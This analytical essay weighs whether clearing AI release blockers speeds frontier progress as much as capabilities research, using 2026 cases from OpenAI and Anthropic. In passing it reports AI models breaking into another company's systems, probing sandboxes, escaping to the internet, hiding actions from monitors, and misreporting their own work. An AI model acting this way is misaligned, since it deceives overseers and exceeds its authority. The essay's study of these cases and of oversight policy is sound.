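# Clearing release blockers versus capabilities research as causes of faster AI progress

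## Two ways of speeding up AI

Research can bring more powerful AI sooner, either directly or indirectly. Capabilities research, meaning work to make the strongest models able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power, does so directly. Safety research can do so indirectly, because some unsolved safety problems, called release blockers, lead a developer or a government to hold back a model's release. Solving or working around a release blocker is called deployment unblocking. It lets the developer sell the model and collect user data sooner, and perhaps build the next model sooner.

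Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January, but its testers find that the model would help people carry out cyberattacks, so the company doesn't release it. One team builds a safeguard, a filter that catches such requests, and the model goes on sale on 1 April. Without that team, the company would not have had a working filter until 1 July. Meanwhile, another team finds a training method that gets the same result with a fifth less computing power. The company plans to start training its next, stronger model on 1 September, and the run would take 100 days with the old method and its present chips. How many days earlier does the stronger model arrive because of each team?

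The training method shortens the run from 100 days to 80, so the stronger model arrives 20 days earlier. The filter moves the release forward by 91 days, which gives the company three extra months of sales. If it spends the proceeds on chips and has 5 percent more of them by September, the run takes about 95 days and the stronger model arrives five days earlier. If chip makers have already sold the year's output, the company can't get more chips in time and the stronger model arrives no earlier. But if the company had also been withholding the current model from its own engineers, who would have used it to write and test training code, the filter might save more time than the training method. These figures are made up, and different ones could easily reverse which saves more time. In real cases too, releasing a model 91 days earlier can bring progress forward by five days, not at all, or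 by quite a lot.

### Capability, lag and gain

Frontier capability is what the strongest existing models can do, even if only their developers can use them. Deployed capability is what the models available to customers can do. In the example, frontier capability rose on 1 January and deployed capability rose on 1 April. The release lag is the time between a model being ready and going on sale, which here is three months.

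Real companies have such gaps. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The frontier had advanced, but most customers did not yet have access to the new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the AI developer Anthropic, gives a second-hand figure for the length of one such gap. It reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, about four months.

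The time gain of an action is the number of days by which the frontier reaches a given level earlier because of it. If the frontier would reach level *C* on date *T*₀(*C*) without the action, and reaches it on date *T*₁(*C*) with the action, then

time gain at *C* = *T*₀(*C*) − *T*₁(*C*).

The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, so the filter team gets credit for only 91 days of earlier release, because somebody else would have finished a filter by July. The gain is also specific to a level of capability, and the same action may have a different gain at the next level. An earlier release is not in itself a time gain. If the filter had brought in no money, data or help for the engineers, customers would have had their model 91 days sooner, but the frontier would have been no further along.

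### What moves the frontier

A training run produces a stronger model by using a very large number of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Computing power is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Algorithms are the methods that turn this computation into ability. For a given run, a method that needs half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The data a model learns from includes text, computer code, records of completed tasks and people's judgments of its answers. Researchers find the methods, run the experiments and work out why a run has failed, and AI models now do part of that work. Money pays for all of this.

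In the example, the capabilities team's better training method is itself an input to AI progress. The other team's earlier release supplies money and data, which take time to turn into chips, staff or better training material.

Proposals to slow AI down aim at the same inputs. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei named two ways to do it, either limiting the computing power that goes into AI research or blocking training and deployment until matching safeguards exist. Staff matter as well. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams (inference means running finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 in that direction. The invented example left out the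 effect of moving staff. If the engineers who built the filter would otherwise have been improving the training method, their absence may have delayed the company's frontier work by more days than the early sales saved.

### Wei Dai's argument

The best-known recent case for treating some safety work as a cause of faster AI comes from Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk. In November 2025 Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divided safety problems according to who can see them. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers understand well enough to hold back a release over it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow, or in a common blind spot. His reasoning runs as follows:

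1. While a legible problem is visibly unsolved, leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI or to allow its deployment.
2. Solving legible problems therefore brings forward the date at which someone deploys AGI or ASI, that is, AI at or far above the human level across the board.
3. There are also illegible problems, and decision-makers may well go ahead with those unsolved.
4. An earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.
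5. So, for someone who cares above all about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster), work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much as work on capabilities does.

When asked for examples of problems that hold up releases, Dai gave "wokeness for xAI" (Elon Musk's AI company) and, for most developers, a model that says it wants humanity extinct or helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. Examples of illegible problems are harder to give, because most readers will not recognize them as problems, and he left them out of the post. A few days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which includes the likelihood that advanced technology will favor attackers over defenders and the danger of relying on AI for safety research when the AI is bad at philosophy.

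Dai acknowledged that legibility is a matter of degree and that he treated it as all-or-nothing for simplicity. He ranked illegible above legible work on the assumption that other things, such as how easy the problems are to solve, are equal. He also suspected that the idea was older than his post and had come up in the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people rate highly.

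The first premise drew the most doubt, because several commenters did not believe that companies wait for anything. Dai answered that they could replace "legible safety problems" with problems "actually likely to gate deployment" and keep the rest of the argument. This seems right, and it usefully limits the argument to release blockers. How many of those exist is a question of fact about companies and governments. Dai also applied the argument in reverse, saying that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because decision-makers then have a reason to wait. That work creates a release blocker and lengthens the release lag.

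### How far the resemblance goes

Dai called such safety work "similar to" capabilities research. They are similar in that both bring a date forward, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. It also doesn't show whether the frontier of AI capabilities advances at all, because his argument is about the date of deployment.

Suppose a company finishes an AGI in January 2030, but a release blocker would delay its deployment until January 2031. If a team solves the problem at once, the company deploys a year earlier, and everyone working on the illegible problems has one year less before deployment, as Dai feared. But the AGI existed in January 2030 either way, so the time gain at that level of capability is zero. A better training method might have moved the finishing date to 2029. Dai's argument can therefore be sound even if clearing release blockers never advances the frontier. Revenue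 from releases in 2026 and 2027 could, however, pay for the chips that make an AGI possible in 2030 rather than 2031. That would be a real time gain, but it is a separate claim, and Dai's post gives no mechanism for it, since it doesn't discuss revenue or user data.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison in the replies. He distrusted arguments that a clear improvement does harm because other people respond to it badly. He thought capabilities research was different because it directly involves building a dangerous thing, whatever anyone else decides. Dai replied that a theoretical advance doesn't directly build anything either, and that even a more capable model does harm only if other people deploy it too early or fail to secure it.

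Dai's reply is persuasive about harm, since both kinds of work need somebody else to make a mistake before they cause any. Wentworth's contrast holds up better when the question is pace. A new filter leads to a stronger model only if the developer decides to release the product, customers pay for it, the developer spends the income on training, and a supplier has chips to sell. Any of these steps can fail or take a year. A tested training method only needs a team to adopt it for the next run. This is a difference of degree, and an abstract theorem about learning may be more steps away from a stronger model than a filter that allows a best-selling product to be released.

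Another commenter questioned how much weight Dai put on deployment. The commenter granted that release matters to a company's finances, and hence to its research budget, but said a catastrophe could begin during testing or even during training. If so, when a dangerous model first exists matters at least as much as when customers get it.

### Release date, frontier date and whether sooner is better

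Three questions are easy to confuse: when a given model goes on sale, when someone builds a stronger one, and whether either happening sooner would be good.

Press coverage of Anthropic in November 2026 confused two delays. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, reached a higher standard. It had also moved the start of early training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Johnson mistakenly applied the six-week delay to the public release. Holding back a release lengthens the release lag but doesn't move the frontier, at least at first. Starting training later delays the frontier, though perhaps by less than six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime,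 as Business Today noted, and a run that starts in January can use its results.

Anthropic also barred itself from using a new model in research on future models for 14 days after training it. According to the passage of Amodei's essay that Johnson quoted, the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. A safeguard that ends such a restriction can speed up research even if it leads to no sales.

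OpenAI's case in September 2026 is harder to classify because it involved both a release and training. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a week after it paused the training of its most advanced models. Both decisions had to do with AI systems that exceeded their authorization. A fix that satisfied the company only about the product would have brought the release date forward, but one that also let training resume would have brought forward the frontier date as well. Safety work can therefore speed up frontier progress directly, by letting a stopped training run resume, as well as indirectly through revenue.

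Whether sooner is better depends on what one expects from AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expected very large benefits for medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, along with serious risks that depend on how people build the technology. Dai considered the time left to address problems that nobody in charge has noticed. They could agree on how much earlier a safeguard would bring the next model and still disagree about whether to build the safeguard. Comparing clearing release blockers with capabilities research involves only dates, so it does not require settling that disagreement.

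### One piece of work, both effects

An external filter that blocks requests about cyberattacks doesn't make a model more capable, and a faster training method doesn't help release a model that is already finished. Much research falls between these cases. The clearest example is research on reliability, which means that an AI system does what its user wants without causing damage along the way.

In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, described a house-cleaning robot that engineers might train by reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores the robot's behavior and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the formula rewards removing dust, the robot throws out valuable objects because they are dusty and tears open sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. No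 short formula covers everything a householder cares about. Safety researchers were working on techniques for giving a system the right goals without a hand-written formula. Garfinkel argued that until such techniques exist, nobody can build a robot that even appears to be trying to clean a house, let alone one a company would want to sell.

The release lag for the cleaning robot is zero because there is no finished robot to release. The technique that makes the robot safe enough to sell also makes it able to clean, so the work is both deployment unblocking and capabilities research. Garfinkel took some comfort from this, since companies would have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem and could not get far until they did. Dai starts from a similar block but treats its removal as a loss of time.

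GPT-6.1 Astra was a somewhat similar case. Beaumont reported that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. A training technique that kept the persistence but removed the unauthorized behavior would let OpenAI release the held model and start selling it sooner. It would also make every later model better at long tasks, because a system that stays within its instructions wastes less of its work. An estimate that counted the technique only as safety work or only as capabilities research would miss one of these gains.

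## When solving a safety problem brings a release forward

In the invented example, one team's filter brought a model's release forward by 91 days. That figure is right only if the company would have kept the model off the market until somebody dealt with the harmful requests, and if nothing else was delaying the release. It also requires that the company had no easy workaround, such as switching off a feature or selling only to trusted customers, and that nobody else would have finished a filter before July.

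These conditions interact, and a short calculation shows how. Let *m* be the date on which the developer finishes the model, and let *c* be the date on which a given release blocker stops holding it back. With several blockers,

release date = the latest of *m*, *c*₁, *c*₂, …

A blocker stops mattering once anyone solves it, but also once the developer accepts a workaround or simply gives up waiting, so

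*c* = the earliest of the solution date, the workaround date and the date on which patience runs out.

In the example, the filter is ready on 1 April with the team and on 1 July without it. If the company would have released the model unfiltered on 1 May rather than keep waiting, the team brought the release forward by only 30 days. If the company could instead have switched off the model's cyber functions by 10 April, the team saved nine days. If the company needed until 15 June to protect the model against theft, the team saved 16 days. If the company could have switched off the cyber functions by 10 April but needed until 15 June to protect against theft, it would have released the model on 15 June with or without the team, so the team saved no time.

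### Do developers really wait?

Several people who replied to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that unsolved safety problems hold back releases. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot Grok called itself by that name. Another said rushed releases have been normal since software moved from physical discs to servers, because companies let the first users find the bugs and fix them later. A third expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

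Dai's narrower argument still holds despite these doubts, but it covers only problems that do delay deployment, which excludes much safety work. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely, for example, that Anthropic would slow down because its model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave, was poor. On that view, improving the spec would make the released model behave better without bringing the release forward.

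The companies' written rules give the doubters some support. Early frontier safety policies, in which developers explain how they will manage the risks of their strongest models, included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's rules of April 2025 also allow it to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates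 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explained. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management decides. At both companies, then, how long a release is held back for better safeguards may depend on what a rival does.

Developers still held models back in 2026. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos began in the same month that the company dropped its pledge. Tech Trenches quotes his estimate that the hold lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No outsider has confirmed the dates or the loss. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

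Even when a hold is well documented, nobody learns how long the developer would have waited to release the model without the improved safeguards. Anthropic might have sold Mythos in July with no further work, or kept it back for another year. Anyone who claims that a safeguard brought a release forward by the full length of the hold, or by more, is guessing at how long the developer would otherwise have waited.

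### How OpenAI worked around Astra's cyber abilities

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented release of 2026 in which a safety problem caused a delay. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous "several weeks" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

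OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the warning, but the safety work may have delayed the release by more or less than that. The delay was shorter if Astra was not yet ready for sale on 7 August. It may have been longer because OpenAI had already stopped some of Astra's training after an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI used the time partly to make the model harder to trick. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop an unauthorized action while the model is working, and a stricter rule for accounts it considers risky.

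However, OpenAI did not find a reliable way to tell an attacker's request from a defender's. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks from everybody, including requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a flaw). Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work at first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rest of the product went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to get it within days.

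If a researcher had worked out in August how to tell attackers from defenders, the general release would probably still have happened on about the same date, because OpenAI already had an acceptable workaround. But security firms could have bought functions that OpenAI withheld from them. Some ordinary customers would also have had less trouble, since OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Better refusals, by contrast, may well have brought the release forward, because the workaround relied on the model refusing banned requests even when users tried to persuade it to comply.

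### Two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had no such workaround for the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in late September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two areas where the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

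OpenAI could not easily disable either fault. It could remove cyber functions from Astra and still have a product, but a model that misreports its own work does so in every kind of task. Fixing the dishonesty alone would not have allowed the release, because the model would still have tended to exceed its instructions. Whoever then fixed the second fault would seem to deserve credit for ending the entire delay, although both fixes were necessary. In such cases, it is sensible to credit the two pieces of work jointly.

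OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, the company had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. Competition should weaken this kind of blocker less than most, since a developer gains little by rushing out a product that annoys its customers. Dai's example of "wokeness for xAI" is somewhat similar.

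The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI hoped to produce later GPT-6 models by applying further reinforcement learning to the same base model. A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data, so most of the expensive work could still be used. Fixing the two faults may never lead to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra itself, but it could bring forward the release of a successor built on the same base.

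### Who else would have fixed it?

Someone replying to Dai described his argument as an application of replaceability, the old question among effective altruists of whether somebody else would have done the job anyway. Developers would often have cleared a release blocker themselves, and quickly, because they lose money while they wait.

OpenAI's pause in September gives some idea of how quickly a developer can fix a safety problem that is holding it up. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If an outside expert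 had reported one of those weaknesses in August, that would have saved OpenAI at most 11 days, and really much less, because the agents found several ways out, including unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services.

One of the flaws already had a partial fix. The programmers who maintain Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, had corrected the underlying error in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they did not release a new version at the time, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Because nobody had installed the correction, it did not clear the blocker, and OpenAI's agents could still find the flaw in September.

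Large developers can also reassign staff, as Anthropic did in late 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had by then found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. One more engineer would hardly change the release date when the effort is already that large.

Research that takes years is harder to replace. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behavior to several long-running lines of alignment work, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. A company can't complete that kind of work in the few weeks before a launch. If this is typical, the people with the most influence over release dates are those who worked on a problem years before it blocked anything, when few others were interested. Dai's argument concerns problems that decision-makers already understand, which are the ones developers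 are most likely to assign their own staff to.

### Gates on release, on internal use and on training

Developers also hold models back at points before customer release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, practical use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A gate is a point where a developer or a government can stop a model in this way, and its position largely determines how safety work affects the pace of AI.

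When a gate blocks only release, the developer's engineers can still use the finished model and train its successor. Clearing that gate therefore affects frontier capability only through what the release brings in, such as revenue (see the next section). A gate on internal use stops those engineers from using the model, and a gate on training stops the developer from making a stronger model at all.

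OpenAI described a case of the second kind, in which a safety problem held up internal use, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In the first half of the year, a few employees used an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. One of its tasks came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains. It then spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the result on a public website, although it had been told to share it only within the company. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use, built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited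 access.

No customer was waiting for that model, and OpenAI earned nothing directly by restoring access, but its engineers regained an assistant that could improve training methods. The schedule itself may have been of little use, because a method that works on a small network may not work on a frontier model.

When training can't start until a safety problem is solved, clearing release blockers and capabilities research are no longer separate causes of faster progress. Suppose a developer has a better training method and enough chips, but will not start the run until it can monitor the model reliably. The stronger model then depends on both the safety team that builds the monitor and the capabilities team that devised the method, and a week's delay by either may delay the model by a week.

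OpenAI's rules suggest that such cases will become more common. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the lower level, "High", must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the higher level, "Critical", must also have them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, so the same broad problem, a model that is too good at breaking into computers, was now delaying training as well as deployment.

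### The training pauses of August and September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, starting it on 28 August once it had met new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The 11-day pause began less than three weeks later.

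| What the developer held back | Gate | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Tech Trenches) | Release | February to June | About four months |
| Latest OpenAI models, reinforcement learning only (OpenAI) | Training | Between mid-July and 18 August | Two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Development and release | Until 3 September | "Several weeks" |
| OpenAI's most capable models (The Tribune) | Training and internal use | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
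| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Release | From late September, still held on 18 November | At least seven weeks |
| Anthropic's next model (Mathur) | Training | November to January 2027 | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's two general pauses add up to 25 days. Avoiding them by having safeguards ready in advance would probably have brought its next level of capability forward by somewhat less than that, because smaller-scale training continued after the first pause while the largest run waited, and researchers could learn something from it. But the pauses were not the only source of delay. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the engineering work that its new security standards required, and many research jobs stayed idle until staff had moved them to safer systems.

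The new monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference being monitored, with large differences between jobs. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model makes many attempts at a task. If a run consisted entirely of monitored inference and the company had no spare chips, a 100-day run would take 120 days. A safety team that halved the overhead would then save ten days per run, the kind of gain one expects from capabilities research. Real runs include other computation, so both the delay and the saving would be smaller.

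A pause at one company also doesn't necessarily hold back the frontier. Amodei explained that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a rival would have reached the next level first anyway, safeguards that spare OpenAI a pause help it keep up but don't change when the first developer gets there.

### From October to December 2026

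Meanwhile, OpenAI tried to make its emergency measures routine. On 29 September it published guidelines for what it hopes will become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reported that OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea to training, but cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. They call for attacks on the company's own sandboxes to find gaps, live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and limits on how far a model may recognize that it is being tested before the developer must stop. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would approve the run.

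If developers do this seriously, every large training run will include gathering the evidence, and a faster way to measure alignment will shorten that step each time. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". On 18 November it wrote that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

It is difficult for outsiders to check whether a gate has opened for good reason. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had resumed three weeks before the announcement. A gate can open because the developer believes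 a safeguard works, and the stronger model then arrives just as soon whether or not the developer is right.

Anthropic's delay has similar limits. The company first disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it described putting off pretraining "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, though hostile, concluded that Anthropic had probably postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but noted that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it held back some newer models from general release. Amodei attributed the training delay to a higher standard of safety rather than an incident. Anthropic intends to wait longer if the safeguards are still inadequate in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期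 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Until then, Anthropic's security staff have at least as much influence over the date of its next model as the researchers who will train it.

Some waiting periods are fixed, so safety work cannot shorten them. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model in research, and Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait about 60 to 90 days. He also proposes a legal block on training and deployment, which developers could lift by solving the safety problem. The block would at least prevent them from giving up on the problem and going ahead anyway.

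*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that on 30 November OpenAI argued for common rules, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Under its proposal, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise them as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behavior. If the whole industry kept to such a limit, nobody could pass it by buying more chips or finding a better training method, and the next advance in frontier capability would have to wait for research on monitoring.

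## How earlier sales and investment pay for stronger models

Money is the most obvious thing that an earlier release contributes to the next model. In the invented example of the cyber filter, three extra months of sales paid for 5 percent more chips. A real company gets from sales to chips by the same route:

extra research computing = extra sales × share left after the costs of selling × share of the remainder spent on research computing ÷ price of computing power

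Research computing here covers both experiments and training runs. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts in a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and most figures for it originally come from press reports.

### How much more the company sells

Extra sales are what customers spend only because the model was released earlier. Suppose the company in the example took in $10 million a day in March with its old model, and averages $16 million a day from April to June with the new one. That is an increase of $6 million a day, or $546 million over the 91 days. But demand for the old model was rising too, and without the release it would have averaged $13 million a day over the same months. The filter team therefore brought in $3 million a day, or $273 million, which is half of the increase. From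 July the company sells the new model in either case.

Anthropic earns more from its new models than it would have lost if their release had been delayed. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, quotes a disclosure that model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, or more than $13.5 billion. Anthropic replaces its models every few months, and if a release had been late, many customers would have kept paying for the previous version. A new model also sells better largely because capabilities research has enabled it to do more, while the safeguard that clears it for release only affects when customers can start buying it. New versions can even reduce income for a while. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new versions, together with contractual discounts, cost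 the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 also doesn't follow its releases in any simple way. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, although Amodei says the company was holding back Mythos from February to June. In the third quarter, after the hold ended, growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributed the slowdown to models that compared less well with those of rivals, data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model, and perhaps the season. The slowdown isn't evidence that releasing a model hurts sales, and anyone who compared sales before and after the hold ended would probably get even the direction of the effect wrong.

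Sales grew so fast without the strongest model because customers wanted more of the existing ones than Anthropic could supply. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's note, puts the company's run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion in late May. It also quotes Amodei's remark that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter. That can only be an annual pace, since the run rate roughly tripled. The company's own later figures are about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Anthropic had planned for far less. As The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported, its projection for the whole of 2026 was $15.2 billion, and it took in more than twice that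 in nine months. (OpenAI, according to the same article, expected a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2025.)

Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). If so, the supply of chips limited its sales more than the hold on Mythos did. If Anthropic had released Mythos in March, the model would have run largely on chips already busy with older models. Revenue would have risen only to the extent that customers paid more per hour of chip time. They may well have done so for a much better model, but that would have raised revenue less than opening a new market.

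Some extra sales also come at the expense of another developer. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that two huge Anthropic customers, Meta and Microsoft, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools, and that daily use of OpenAI's programming tool Codex has risen tenfold since early August. When a release wins customers back from a rival, the developer's chip budget grows and the rival's shrinks. This speeds up progress at the frontier if the winner is closer to the next level of capability, and may slow it if the customers leave the leader.

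### What is left of a dollar

A developer can't spend all its revenue on research, because it has to pay for the computing power that answers customers' requests. In 2024, by The Decoder's figures, Anthropic spent $1.94 serving paying users for every dollar they paid, so an earlier release that year would have left it with less for research unless investors made up the difference. By the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of each dollar, according to a calculation from the prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates in *Can AI companies become profitable* that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing power for serving customers.

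| Developer and period | Left from a dollar of sales after serving customers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (The Decoder) | Minus 94 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | 12 cents |
| Anthropic, whole of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40 cents |
| OpenAI, August to December 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 33 cents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | 85 cents |

The middle figures come from press reports and are rougher than those from the prospectus, but the change is too large to be an accounting artifact. Any estimate of how much sales contribute to research therefore depends heavily on its date.

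Marketing and the fees that Anthropic pays to the cloud companies that resell its models took another 19 cents of each dollar of sales in the first half of 2026. That left 66 cents to cover research computing, salaries and other costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing power for training, research and internal use in those six months, on revenue of $16.29 billion, or about 36 cents for each dollar of sales. At the same rate, an extra $1 billion of sales would pay for about $360 million of research computing, or 6 percent of what Anthropic used in half a year.

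This is an average, and the company might spend its next dollar of revenue differently. A year earlier, it spent $1.20 billion on research computing against revenue of $1.16 billion. Investors were funding the spending, so that ratio didn't show how much research an extra dollar of sales would produce. In the first half of 2026, sales nearly covered the company's costs, so the average is at least a plausible guide to what sales could support.

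### Customers and researchers use the same chips

Companies could often use the chips that answer customers' requests to run experiments instead. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on serving customers in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, so customers accounted for a little under a third. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that their share rose to about half in 2025, while OpenAI's total computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to 1.7 million. Computing for training and research would then have roughly tripled while the total more than quadrupled. It grew more slowly than it would have at a company with the same chips and no customers, but a company without customers would be very unlikely to have had that many chips.

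Paying customers used at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing power in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. The company calls its capacity "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that capacity.

Based on the prospectus figures, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 came with about $6.80 of revenue, of which roughly $5.50 remained after fees and marketing. Suppose it moved $100 million worth of capacity from research to customers and earned the average return. The researchers would lose $100 million of computing at once, and the company would have $550 million to spend on replacing it. If it could buy chips straight away at a similar price, the researchers would soon have far more computing than they gave up. If it had to wait a year for the chips, frontier work would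 slow down for a year before it sped up. A new release creates pressure to move capacity in this way when it draws more customers than the company has chips to serve.

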